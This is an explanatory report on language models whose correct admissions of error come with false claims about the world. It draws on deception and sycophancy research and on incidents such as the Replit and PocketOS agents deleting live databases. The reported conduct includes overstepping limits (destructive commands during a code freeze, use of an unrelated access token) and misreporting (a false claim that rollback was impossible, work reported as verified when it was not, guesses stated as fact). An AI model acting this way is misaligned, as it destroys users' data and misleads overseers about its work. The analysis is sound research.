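# False claims about the world inside honest admissions of error by language models

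## What the behaviour is and how it differs from lying, flattery and false confession

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chat assistants run on such models, and so do agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands and reading the output. When a user points out an error, the model often responds with self-criticism, describing what it did and judging it. It can be right about the error and then make a false claim about the world in the next sentence. For example, it may correctly admit that it misread a contract, then describe a law that does not exist. This report is about correct admissions that come with such false claims. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, so the evidence consists of documented cases and experiments on parts of the behaviour.

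### Three kinds of statement

An invented example shows the parts. A tenant pastes her lease into a chat and asks how much notice she must give. The assistant answers thirty days. She objects that this can't be right, and the assistant replies:

> You're right. I told you thirty days, and that was wrong. I gave the most common figure instead of reading the clause properly. Clause 14 of your lease requires sixty days. The thirty-day period comes from the old national standard lease, which the housing ministry withdrew in 2023.

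Clause 14 does require sixty days. There never was a national standard lease.

| Sentence | Kind of statement | Where its test lies |
|---|---|---|
| "I told you thirty days, and that was wrong" | Admission | The transcript |
| "I fell back on the most common figure" | Causal self-explanation | The model's internal processing |
| "Clause 14 of your lease requires sixty days" | External claim (true) | The world: here, the lease |
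| "The thirty-day period comes from the old national standard lease" | External claim (false) | The world: here, housing law |

An admission is a statement that the model did a particular thing wrong. The tenant can check it by scrolling up, and with an agent the log of its commands does the same job. (Strictly, the transcript shows only that the assistant wrote "thirty". To know that thirty is wrong she also needs the lease, which in this case happens to be in the transcript.)

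A causal self-explanation is a claim about why the model made the mistake, which the transcript does not show. The model's network processed the whole lease, whatever weight it gave clause 14, so it is unclear what "reading the clause properly" would refer to. Such an explanation can sound perceptive without anyone having tested it. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers by people aged 17, 28 and 45 and asked them to match answers to writers. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the right labels and asked what had led to the original choices. DeepSeek V4 named stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. When it saw the answers without any framing, the same model had matched only 23% correctly (guessing gives a third), at a mean stated confidence of 88%. Its diagnosis may well be right, since it had assigned the teenager's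 formal, hedged answer to an adult in 38 of 42 trials. But Lee counted words and did not look inside the model, and "stereotyping" is also what people tend to write after such an error.

Nor does it help to ask whether the explanation hangs together. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, separates coherence, which a reader can judge from the text alone, from grounding, which requires a comparison with the facts. In experiments on compiler optimisation (tuning the program that turns source code into machine code) models often chose settings that worked while misidentifying why they worked, and the explanations stayed coherent throughout. The paper defines an observability gap,

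$$\mathrm{Gap}(C,O) = 1 - \frac{I(O;C)}{H(C)},$$

where $C$ stands for the factors that really determine an outcome, $O$ for what an observer can see, $H(C)$ for the uncertainty about those factors and $I(O;C)$ for how much of it the observations remove. At a gap of 0 the observations fix the causes; near 1 they reveal almost nothing about them. Chacón Sartori applies this to models that reason about compilers, but it fits the tenant's position too. She sees a few paragraphs of text, and the causes lie in a computation that she can't see at all.

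An external claim is about anything outside the model's own conduct, and it has to be checked against the world. The user can check the claim about clause 14 in a minute, but checking the one about the housing ministry takes a search that she has to think of doing. She can't tell from the wording which of the two claims needs the search.

### Four combinations

Leave the causal self-explanation aside, since its truth is so hard to settle. An admission and an external claim can then combine in four ways:

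| | External claim true | External claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Admission true | The assistant did say thirty, and clause 14 does require sixty. An ordinary correction. | **The assistant did say thirty, and it traces the figure to a standard lease that never existed. The subject here.** |
| Admission false | The assistant had said sixty all along. It apologises for having said thirty, and cites clause 14 correctly. | The assistant had said sixty all along. It apologises for the error, and now claims that clause 14 requires ninety. |

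The unit of analysis is the single claim. The tenant's answer contains one true external claim and one false one, and the false claim alone puts the answer in the top right-hand cell.

### Lies, flattery and false confessions

A model might also state a falsehood to cover up a fault. Suppose the assistant had told the tenant that her lease broke off before clause 14, when the clause was there and the model had registered it. Whether that is a lie depends on the definition of lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines lying as making a false statement while believing it false, and notes that everyday usage typically also requires an intent to deceive. One of the models trained for the study provides a clear example. It writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then tells her in its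 answer that it has no information about her gender.

It is rarely clear whether a model's false statement is a lie. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held beliefs that contradicted their false statements. A model that has learned to claim the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence by reflex. Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge a circularity. Showing that a model believes something other than what it states already means detecting a lie, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that are detectable in some way.

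*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) avoids the question of belief by defining lying in terms of knowledge and incentive. A model lies when it knows the true answer and its instructions give it a reason to say something else, such as telling it to act as a salesperson who must sell by any means. The paper measures this as $P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{lying intent})$. This suggests a rough check for the tenant's case, which is to ask the assistant about the lease neutrally in a fresh conversation. If it replies that there is no national standard lease, then its apology contradicted something it could get right, and it may have made up the excuse to look better. If it invents the lease again, a lie is a less likely explanation. The fact that the assistant correctly admitted its error doesn't show whether it lied about the lease, because people (and presumably models) can admit one thing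 while lying about another.

The technical term for flattery is sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for it: the user expresses a belief or preference, the model moves towards it, and the move makes the answer less accurate or the model's judgement less independent. Agreeing with a mistaken accusation meets all three, but it makes the *admission* false rather than a claim about the world, so the answer belongs in the bottom row of the table. The tenant's accusation was correct, so agreeing with it did not meet the third condition. The two behaviours can still overlap. If she had added "I suppose they changed the standard lease?" and the assistant had agreed, the false external claim would itself have been sycophantic.

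A model can apologise without admitting an error. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes models that apologise and tell users they have a point, but leave the disputed claim unchanged. The paper warns that users may mistake the apology for a correction.

A model can also confess, without any accuser, to something that never happened. The question sets of Cooney and colleagues contain a natural test for this, because besides asking each model about the behaviour that its training instilled, they ask about behaviours that it does not have. A "yes" to one of those is a false confession. It shares with the tenant's answer the tone of candour, but the falsehood concerns the model's own conduct, so someone with the full record can often refute it without consulting anything else. (OpenAI uses "confession" for something else, a separate report on its own compliance that a model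 learns to give after its main answer.)

### Where the border blurs

Claims about a model's own conduct are easy to separate from claims about the world in a chat about a lease, but harder to separate when an agent describes the computer system it works in. The sentence "My restore command failed because this server keeps no backups" makes three claims. The first, that the agent issued the command, is about its conduct. The other two, that the command failed and that the server keeps no backups, are about the system. The log will normally contain the error message, so the failure can be checked from the log alone. But the log may contain nothing about backups, as when Replit's coding agent told a user in 2025 that a deleted database could not be rolled back. It is therefore practical to split such a sentence into its separate claims, sort each by what it is about, and only then ask what evidence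 could check it.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied agents that write a note to themselves after each failed attempt at a task and read it before the next one. In logs of GPT-3.5 agents doing simulated household chores, they picked out 16 settings in which at least half of the later notes nearly duplicated earlier ones. None of the 121 notes from these settings named the object the task was about. One agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes concerned a tomato and a microwave. The agent really had failed each time, but what it wrote about the task was false. The discrepancy is visible in the log because the simulator displayed the correct task at the start of every attempt. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and when Dixit and colleagues repeated the exercise with the somewhat newer GPT-4o mini, every note named the right object, though the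 agent still solved only 2 of the 16 tasks. The example therefore illustrates the error but doesn't show how often current agents make it.

### Confabulation

Researchers often call false statements of this sort confabulation, a term borrowed from clinical psychology. The medical reference work StatPearls defines confabulation as producing a false memory without intending to deceive. It is nicknamed "honest lying" because the patient believes the memory. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old man with alcohol-related amnesia who believed that his brother had moved abroad and that they hadn't met in years, although the brother was visiting him every week.

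Clinicians have distinguished two forms of confabulation for over a century, and most now use terms from a 1987 paper by Michael Kopelman. *Provoked* confabulations are replies to questions that test memory. Kopelman noted that they resemble the mistakes healthy people make about things they learned long ago, according to Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation*. *Spontaneous* confabulations come without a prompt, and older accounts describe them as grandiose or fantastic. Researchers dispute whether these are two disorders or two degrees of one. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) reports evidence for two disorders among 16 amnesic patients. One woman would pack her suitcase to look after a small son who had long since grown up, yet she added no false words when recalling a word list. Another patient added 37 false words but never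 confabulated in conversation.

The same study tested the popular idea that confabulation fills gaps in memory. Schnider and colleagues asked patients about people, places and words that do not exist ("Who is Princess Lolita?"), and those who confabulated were no more likely than others to supply an answer. This matters because most definitions of confabulation in language models keep only the idea of gap-filling.

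*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tries to apply Kopelman's whole scheme to language models. It measures three clinical features: confident delivery by the entropy of the model's word choices (how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next words), narrative detail by an elaboration ratio, and failed self-monitoring by the gap between stated and actual confidence. The study applied these measures to 200 answers to trivia questions from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them, which the paper divides into 29% spontaneous and 37% provoked. With reasoning off, it refused 69% of the time. Accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without.

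The label "spontaneous" seems doubtful, however, because every one of those answers replied to a direct question. Judged by what triggered them, they were all provoked. The studies measure confidence and elaboration instead, and Schnider and colleagues had already objected that such features are arbitrary as a definition and need not coincide with the absence of a trigger. The assistant's reply to the tenant is also hard to classify under this scheme, because her objection provoked it but nobody had asked where the thirty-day figure came from.

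In this report, "confabulation" means a plausible false statement that fills a gap in knowledge, and it does not imply an intention to deceive. Other researchers use the word more narrowly. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, reserve it for invented facts about entities the model doesn't know. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies it only when the model gives the wrong output whatever is changed at the time of asking, and uses "semantic illusion" for errors that occur even though the model has the relevant information. One advantage of "confabulation" over the more common "hallucination", as *Confabulation* (2024) points out, is that it does not suggest that a model has sensory experiences.

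The analogy doesn't settle whether a model believes its false claims. A clinician calls the patient honest because the patient believes the story, and the patient's behaviour can be evidence of that belief. The woman with the suitcase, for example, acted on her story. An agent may also act on its false notes, but that shows only that the notes shaped its next output. Researchers have used written reasoning, answers to neutral questions and patterns of activity inside the network as proxies for a model's belief, but there is no agreed method for deciding which to trust when they conflict. Calling a false claim a confabulation therefore describes the claim and the lack of evidence for a lie, without establishing that the model was sincere.

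### How a model produces text

Some of the mechanics are less disputed. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given everything in its context (its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or command results) it computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, appends it and starts again. For a context $x$ and an answer $y$ of several tokens,

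$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already written and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous body of text, then adjust it further with example answers and with scores for its own answers.

The model generates the admission and the external claim by the same procedure. When the assistant writes that it said thirty days, the words "thirty days" are in its context. The context contains nothing about the ministry or the year 2023, so the probabilities of those details depend on what the model learned in training. No separate step checks the sentence against the world unless the developer has supplied a tool such as search and the model uses it. *Discrete approach to machine learning* (2025), which promotes a rival design, observes that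 under such a procedure a convincing falsehood can be more probable than a statement of ignorance. The text already written also becomes context for what follows, so once the assistant has written "The thirty-day period comes from", the most likely continuation is a source.

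## Documented cases

In the two best-known cases, an agent deleted a company's live data and then wrote at length about what it had done. One account contained a false claim that did harm, but it is hard to find a false claim in the other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also published excerpts from working sessions in which its staff caught a model's mistakes. These cases are less dramatic, but the logs make them easier to check.

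### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs the code. Lemkin's agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025). He had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still wiped the app's database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

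The account in 80 Level's *AI coding tool deletes months of work for developer* begins with the agent telling Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". This message was true but left out who had cleared the data. When Lemkin asked directly whether the agent had deleted the database during a freeze, it said yes.

The confession that followed mixes several kinds of statement. The agent wrote that it had run the command `npm run db:push` without permission, breaking a directive in the project's instruction file. It said it had panicked because the database appeared empty. It also said it had expected the command to be safe because Drizzle (a tool that keeps a database's structure in line with the code) had reported "No changes detected".

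The agent's statements that it ran an unauthorised command and broke Lemkin's directive are admissions. Lemkin knew what he had forbidden, and anyone with the command log could see what the agent ran.

What Drizzle reported is an external claim, and there is some reason to doubt it. Pushing an unchanged structure should not normally delete anything. Perhaps the message came from another run, or the script did more than its name suggests. The agent's account is also puzzling because the database appeared empty before the agent ran the command that supposedly emptied it. In SaaStr's version, the agent saw empty query results and then ran destructive commands against live data, which would explain the order if the queries were at fault. Outsiders can't settle either point because, as The Stack notes, Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

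"I panicked" is a causal explanation of the agent's own behaviour that nobody was in a position to check. The agent repeated it when Lemkin pressed it on why things had gone as they did, saying it had "panicked instead of thinking", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. A command log could show at most a destructive command soon after an empty query, and both a panicking agent and one calmly carrying out a bad repair would leave that record. To tell the two apart, someone would have had to decide what internal activity would count as panic, then examine the model's activity during the run. Fortune nevertheless lists panicking among the things the agent admitted, next to the unauthorised commands, and SaaStr uses the word (in quotation marks) to explain how the deletion came about.

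The agent's false claim was about recovery. According to Fortune, it told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work in this situation. SaaStr reports a stronger version, in which the agent denied that the function existed and claimed to have "destroyed all database versions". Both claims were false. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted in The Stack, described a rollback that reverses database changes along with everything else, and the data was recovered, so some version of it had survived. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a press interview with Replit's chief executive, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit.

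SaaStr lists the claim under "AI Deception and Hallucination", but according to the same post, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, which is a reason to think it was ignorant. Replit responded by giving it that access, which is the obvious remedy for ignorance but wouldn't do much about deceit. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought either was possible.

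The agent's false claims also made its offence look worse, whereas people who lie about an accident usually play it down. It falsely said that every version of the database was gone. It also told Lemkin, "I destroyed months of work in seconds," when he had been building the app for nine days. (The contact records may have taken longer to gather, so this claim could be partly true, although in the end he lost neither the app nor the records.) A model might still exaggerate to seem contrite, but these falsehoods were poorly suited to escaping blame.

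The false claim "nearly prevented data recovery", according to SaaStr, and delayed it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures. Neither source gives the length of the delay. Lemkin told Fortune that he had relied on what the agent told him about the database, and that he would challenge it if this happened again. So he lost some time believing that the data was gone for good, and came close to not trying to recover it. The deletion did separate harm, which would have been fairly small if the agent had given a correct answer about rollback.

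The Stack describes the affair as a storm in a teacup, questions whether "production" is the right word for a quickly built test project, and suggests that Lemkin should have read the manual. The last criticism is fair, since one public page would have shown that the agent was wrong, but Lemkin had no reason to open that page unless he already doubted the agent's answer.

The published extracts don't establish whether the claim about rollback appeared in the same message as the confession or shortly before or after it. Both belonged to the same exchange about the same deletion, so the case is close to the behaviour defined at the start but not a clear example of it. There may have been an earlier example the day before the deletion came to light, when Lemkin had the agent write an apology by email for previous faults and complained that the email contained lies or half-truths. Tom's Hardware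 doesn't specify which sentences he meant, so they can't be classified.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent then looked for an access token, a sort of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also permitted deletions. The agent used it to tell Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a volume, which is a block of disk storage, and the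 whole thing took nine seconds.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published its full answer. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* takes its title from that answer. Crane treats the answer as testimony, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

Most of the confession concerns the agent's own conduct. The agent admitted that it had not verified anything, had not read Railway's documentation, and had deleted something without being asked. Someone with the session log could confirm these admissions, for instance by checking whether the agent tried to open the documentation before the deletion. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is a causal self-explanation, though it might be easier to test than a claim of panic. Agents often write out their reasoning as they work, and if this one noted its assumption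 before acting, the note would at least predate the apology. Crane's post contains the command and the confession but not the steps between them.

Setting these aside leaves relatively little. The following table lists the claims about the world that the agent made or assumed.

| External claim in the confession | Evidence from elsewhere | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's rules forbid destructive commands in git, a version-control tool, unless the user requests them | Crane finds this consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules | Supported |
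| Deleting a volume is irreversible | The customer had no way to undo it, but Railway recovered the data | True in one sense |
| One volume might serve both staging and production | Railway calls it a production volume and doesn't explain whether environments can share one | Open |
| Railway publishes documentation that would have helped | Its page on backups warns what happens to them when a user wipes a volume | Supported, at least in part |

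Railway's account suggests that the agent was right to call the deletion irreversible, although a similar claim proved false at Replit. Abdelwahab gives that account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletion took effect at once, "with no way to undo it". A reply to sungkhum on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, describes the same difference between the two routes.

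Yet the data survived. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and that he had gone back to a three-month-old backup. On April 27 he announced that Railway's chief executive had written to say the company had recovered everything. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces the chief executive's message. The agent had called the *action* irreversible, which is a narrower claim than saying the data could never be recovered, though most readers wouldn't notice the difference. Had it made the broader claim, it would have repeated the Replit agent's mistake.

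The stronger statements about lost backups came from Crane. He wrote that the agent had deleted the database together with "all volume-level backups", and he had good grounds, since Railway's documentation page *Backups* includes the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab later said that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel. He added that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, whether or not a customer has set up any, but he didn't specify which copy the company used. His account is hard to fully reconcile with the documentation, unless the documentation describes only what customers can reach. Crane had read the relevant page and still overestimated the loss. Whether deleted data can be recovered often depends on arrangements that only the hosting company can see, so a person can get it wrong as easily as a model.

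The sentence in the confession that made the headlines, "I violated every principle I was given," may be exaggerated. It is a claim about the agent's own conduct, and the agent then listed four failings. The one rule it quoted at length concerns git, which it hadn't used. The agent argued that deleting a volume was worse than the git commands the rule mentions. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but it doesn't show that the agent broke *every* instruction it had. If the sentence is exaggerated, it belongs with the false admissions, whether or not the claims around it are true.

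PocketOS therefore isn't a confirmed case of a correct admission that contains a false claim about the world. Crane also doesn't describe any way in which the confession added to the damage. The deletion left rental firms with customers at the counter on a Saturday morning and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

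### Sessions with Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of Claude Mythos 5 and its more restricted public version, Claude Fable 5. It includes failures from everyday work inside the company, which Anthropic collected as evidence that the model could not yet replace its human researchers and engineers. Anthropic chose the printed examples for their severity, representativeness, breadth and ease of understanding, not for the quality of the model's apologies. They are therefore a somewhat fairer sample of self-criticism than incidents that became news because of a striking confession.

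The sample consisted of 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of the model. Claude itself screened the transcripts, under two separate instructions. One told it to look for issues that were clearly problems and seemed fixable. The other was for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make and that would raise eyebrows among colleagues. Anthropic then grouped the results into clusters and gave the size of each one it illustrated:

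| Cluster | Count out of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reports work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Works around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignores an explicit instruction, format rule or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invents key details that it never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In the example for the largest cluster, a user had released a change to a live system and asked the model to watch for trouble. After about six minutes the model reported that all was well, and an hour later it still reported no reason to switch the change off. It had been searching the logs for one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type had built up under different names.

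Once it was clear that something had gone wrong, the model wrote that its earlier report "was wrong" and named both the error it had searched for and the one it had missed. It also raised its estimate of the number of affected requests from between 37,000 and 54,000 to about a million. These figures are external claims, but the model took them from logs, and Anthropic also says in its summary that the first estimate was too low by a factor of 20. Up to this point the session is an ordinary correction, in which the admission is true and evidence supports the claims.

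Then the model listed a third type of error as part of the same incident. The user thought this error was strange and asked whether the model was sure. The model compared the times and found that the alert had gone off at 21:34, about three and a half minutes before the user's change took effect, so the change could not have caused it. The model had copied the item, without checking it, from a subagent, a second instance of Claude to which it had given part of the work.

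Of these examples, this is the closest match to the behaviour this report is about. During a review in which it had correctly described its own failure, the model made a false statement about the world that sounded like just another finding. The user noticed because the error seemed odd to someone who knew the system. It wasn't an isolated lapse, since the model later told the user that this was the third time such an objection had "caught something real". However, the admission about the missed errors and the false claim about the alert are far apart in the transcript, so they belong to the same review but not the same answer.

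The model also wrote that the right mechanism had been in the data all along and that its prose "kept compressing away the load-bearing detail". This explanation sounds more technical than panic, but it is the same kind of statement, and the transcript contains no test of it. A reader can confirm that details went missing from the summaries, but not whether a tendency to compress removed them.

The self-criticism in the other two relevant sessions contains no false claims, at least in the parts Anthropic printed. In one, a user asked the model to rebuild a revenue report. The model ran several checks without running the report itself, then said it had verified the work "end-to-end". The user ran the report and immediately got an error. The model then acknowledged that it had relied on offline checks, and added that a real run would have exposed the fault. Claims about what would have happened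 usually can't be tested, but the user had just tested this one by running the report.

In the other session, the model was helping a user look for bugs in a credential vault, which stores passwords and access tokens. It reported that if two vaults held tokens with the same name, it was "indeterminate" which one the system would use, so one customer's requests might go through with another customer's credentials. That would be a serious security flaw. The user suspected that nobody had shown this. The model looked up the session in which it was supposed to have run the test and found no activity. It conceded that "indeterminate" implied an observation, when "we never looked".

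The empty session proves that the concession is accurate, but the flaw in the vaults could still exist even though the model had no evidence for it. If the model had gone on to assure the user that the vaults were safe, it would have made a new claim about the world with as little support as the old one, right after a very convincing piece of self-criticism. It doesn't do so in the printed excerpt.

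### From cases to a frequency

It would be useful to know how often a correct admission comes with a false external claim. Published incidents can't supply the figure. Suppose that models give $N$ answers containing a correct admission, that a share $r$ of these also contain a false external claim, and that someone discovers and publicises a fraction $d$ of the false ones. The number of cases that become public is then about

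$$C = N \times r \times d.$$

The number of public cases reflects only the product of two rates: $r$, the share of admissions that contain a false claim, and the share of those claims that become known. Ten public cases from a million admissions could mean that $r$ is 1% and one false claim in a thousand becomes known, but could just as well mean that $r$ is 10% and one in ten thousand does.

The fraction $d$ also varies between incidents. Press interest differs a good deal even when incidents are similar. The AI Incident Database lists five reports on the Replit deletion but only one on a similar event from the same month, in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, reportedly deleted a user's files. The content of the false claim also affects $d$. Someone who believes that a database is beyond recovery has no reason to try to recover it, and so never finds out that the claim was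 false. The Replit agent's claim is known to be false because the data was recovered. If Lemkin had given up, the same exchange would have been recorded as a case of an agent destroying data and honestly admitting it. Collections of incidents are therefore likely to miss many false claims that discourage people from checking them, and these are also among the most harmful to believe.

Anthropic's counts are out of 886 uses, many of which presumably gave the model nothing to admit, so they can't show how often admissions contain false claims. The clusters also describe the original mistakes, and a false statement made while admitting a mistake could fall into any of them or none. The smallest cluster has only three cases, too few for a precise estimate. Even if the screening missed nothing, the 95% interval for its true share runs from about 0.07% to 1%.

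It probably missed some. A model that reads a transcript can detect that a test session was empty, or that an alert came too early, because the transcript contains the contradiction. It is much less likely to detect a false statement about something the transcript doesn't cover. The national standard lease that the tenant's assistant invented might well have gone undetected. To estimate $r$, a researcher would have to collect the admissions first, confirm that they are correct, list the external claims that accompany them, and check each claim against sources outside the conversation.

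The cases also don't explain why the false claims occur. The Replit agent had no access to the documentation on rollback, while Mythos 5 had logs and mostly got its corrections right. This comparison doesn't establish that access to records made the difference, because the models are about a year apart, the tasks were different, and Anthropic selected the examples. Access to the evidence was also not enough in the release incident, where the model repeated its subagent's false claim even though the line it copied gave the time of the alert as "T−4 min", four minutes before the change.

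## How a model comes to admit an error correctly

To admit an error correctly, a model needs some sign that its answer was wrong. Often the sign is in the context: a user objects, a command fails, or a log records what an agent did. Otherwise the sign has to come from the model's own processing of the answer it just wrote. In most of the documented correct admissions, something in the context pointed to the error. Lemkin asked the Replit agent outright whether it had deleted his database, and Claude Mythos 5 could search the logs that held the 77,000 errors it had missed.

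### Evidence in the context

The tenant's assistant could admit its mistake without knowing anything about housing law, because the tenant had told it that thirty days couldn't be right, and both its earlier answer and clause 14 were still in the context. So the accuracy of the admission is not evidence that the model knows where the thirty-day figure comes from. Likewise, an agent whose log records a deletion can report the deletion accurately without knowing anything about the backups.

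A model can even make mostly correct admissions without checking anything. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of users' objections are right, and that the model admits an error with probability $a$ when the user is right and $b$ when the user is wrong. The share of its admissions that are correct is then

$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\, b}.$$

If the model agrees with everyone, $a$ equals $b$ and the share is $\pi$. If users are right 90% of the time, 90% of the model's admissions would be correct, and all the knowledge behind them would come from the users.

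Real models aren't that compliant, but they do react to objections that contain no evidence. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, researchers challenged the answers of 14 models with scripted objections, whether or not the answers were right. The models apologised explicitly in 33% of 32,340 replies. About 96% of the original answers to the factual questions were correct, so most of the apologies on those questions were presumably for mistakes the models hadn't made. Mild objections ("I don't think that's quite right") drew an apology 22.5% of the time and strong ones ("That's completely false") 42.4%, although the strong wording gives the model no more reason to think it was wrong. Apologies were only weakly related to changes of position. Models kept their original claim in 59% of the replies with an apology and 68% of those without.

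*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their answers than to advice that agreed with them, in a way that departs from Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. They also became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, so a model can seem committed to an answer until someone objects, and then abandon it too easily.

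Sometimes a question is enough. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, it confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of the 40 questions on each. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. (One of the traits was inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do, so a few of those confessions may have been true.)

A model that accepts a claim from the context may also add support of its own. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 2,763 replies in which models had adopted a misleading claim they had been given. When Llama 4 Maverick was asked about The Hague and given "Douglas County" as the misleading answer, it wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Nebraska. It claimed independent knowledge of the misleading answer in 15% of its replies, though the study's adjusted estimate is nearer 9%. The unadjusted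 rates for GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek V3 and Claude were about 5% or 6%. Unlike these claims, a user's correction is usually true, but nothing obvious would stop a model from embellishing it in the same way.

### Errors in the model's own text

Without an objection, models often leave an error standing that they could have corrected. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. In one example, a user's message asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and gives the answer as 3, and the model points out that it is 2. When the model's own reply contained "The answer is 3", it simply stopped there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

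$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28% of the same errors in its own text would have a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower on its own text. The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models behind the Replit agent, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

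Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about what is wrong, so the models must already have been able to make the correction. Tsui attributes the failure to training examples, because in several widely used collections the typical example answer contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Further training on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

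These were mostly planted errors. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Perhaps they didn't know enough to catch the rest, in which case an instruction to wait would not have helped much.

### Retraction without prompting

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied unprompted admissions of error, which they call retractions. A model retracts an answer if it acknowledges, immediately and without being asked to check, that the answer is wrong or doesn't meet the user's requirements.

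Yang and Jia used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. The first asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The second asks for a child of a named parent ("Name a child of Joe Jackson"), which is hard because models recall a celebrity's parents more easily than they recall the celebrity from the parents. They collected each model's answers and then asked the model about those answers in separate questions. If a model had named Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, they asked it where she was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to these questions contradicted it, so the model had the means to notice its error. They also kept correct answers, to see whether models would retract those. Finally, they put each answer back into the model's reply and let the model continue.

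| Model | Birthplace: wrong answers retracted | Birthplace: retractions that were justified | Parents: wrong answers retracted | Parents: retractions that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 90% | 15% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% | 88% | 3% | 97% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13% | 99% | 1.5% | 88% |

The models rarely retracted an answer, but when they did, they were usually right. The parent questions make Qwen's and Olmo's retractions look somewhat more accurate than they are, because those sets contained 1,000 wrong answers and far fewer correct ones. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, retracted 53% of its wrong answers on the birthplace questions, and 91% of its retractions were justified. So a model can correctly admit an error without a user's help, at least on questions like these.

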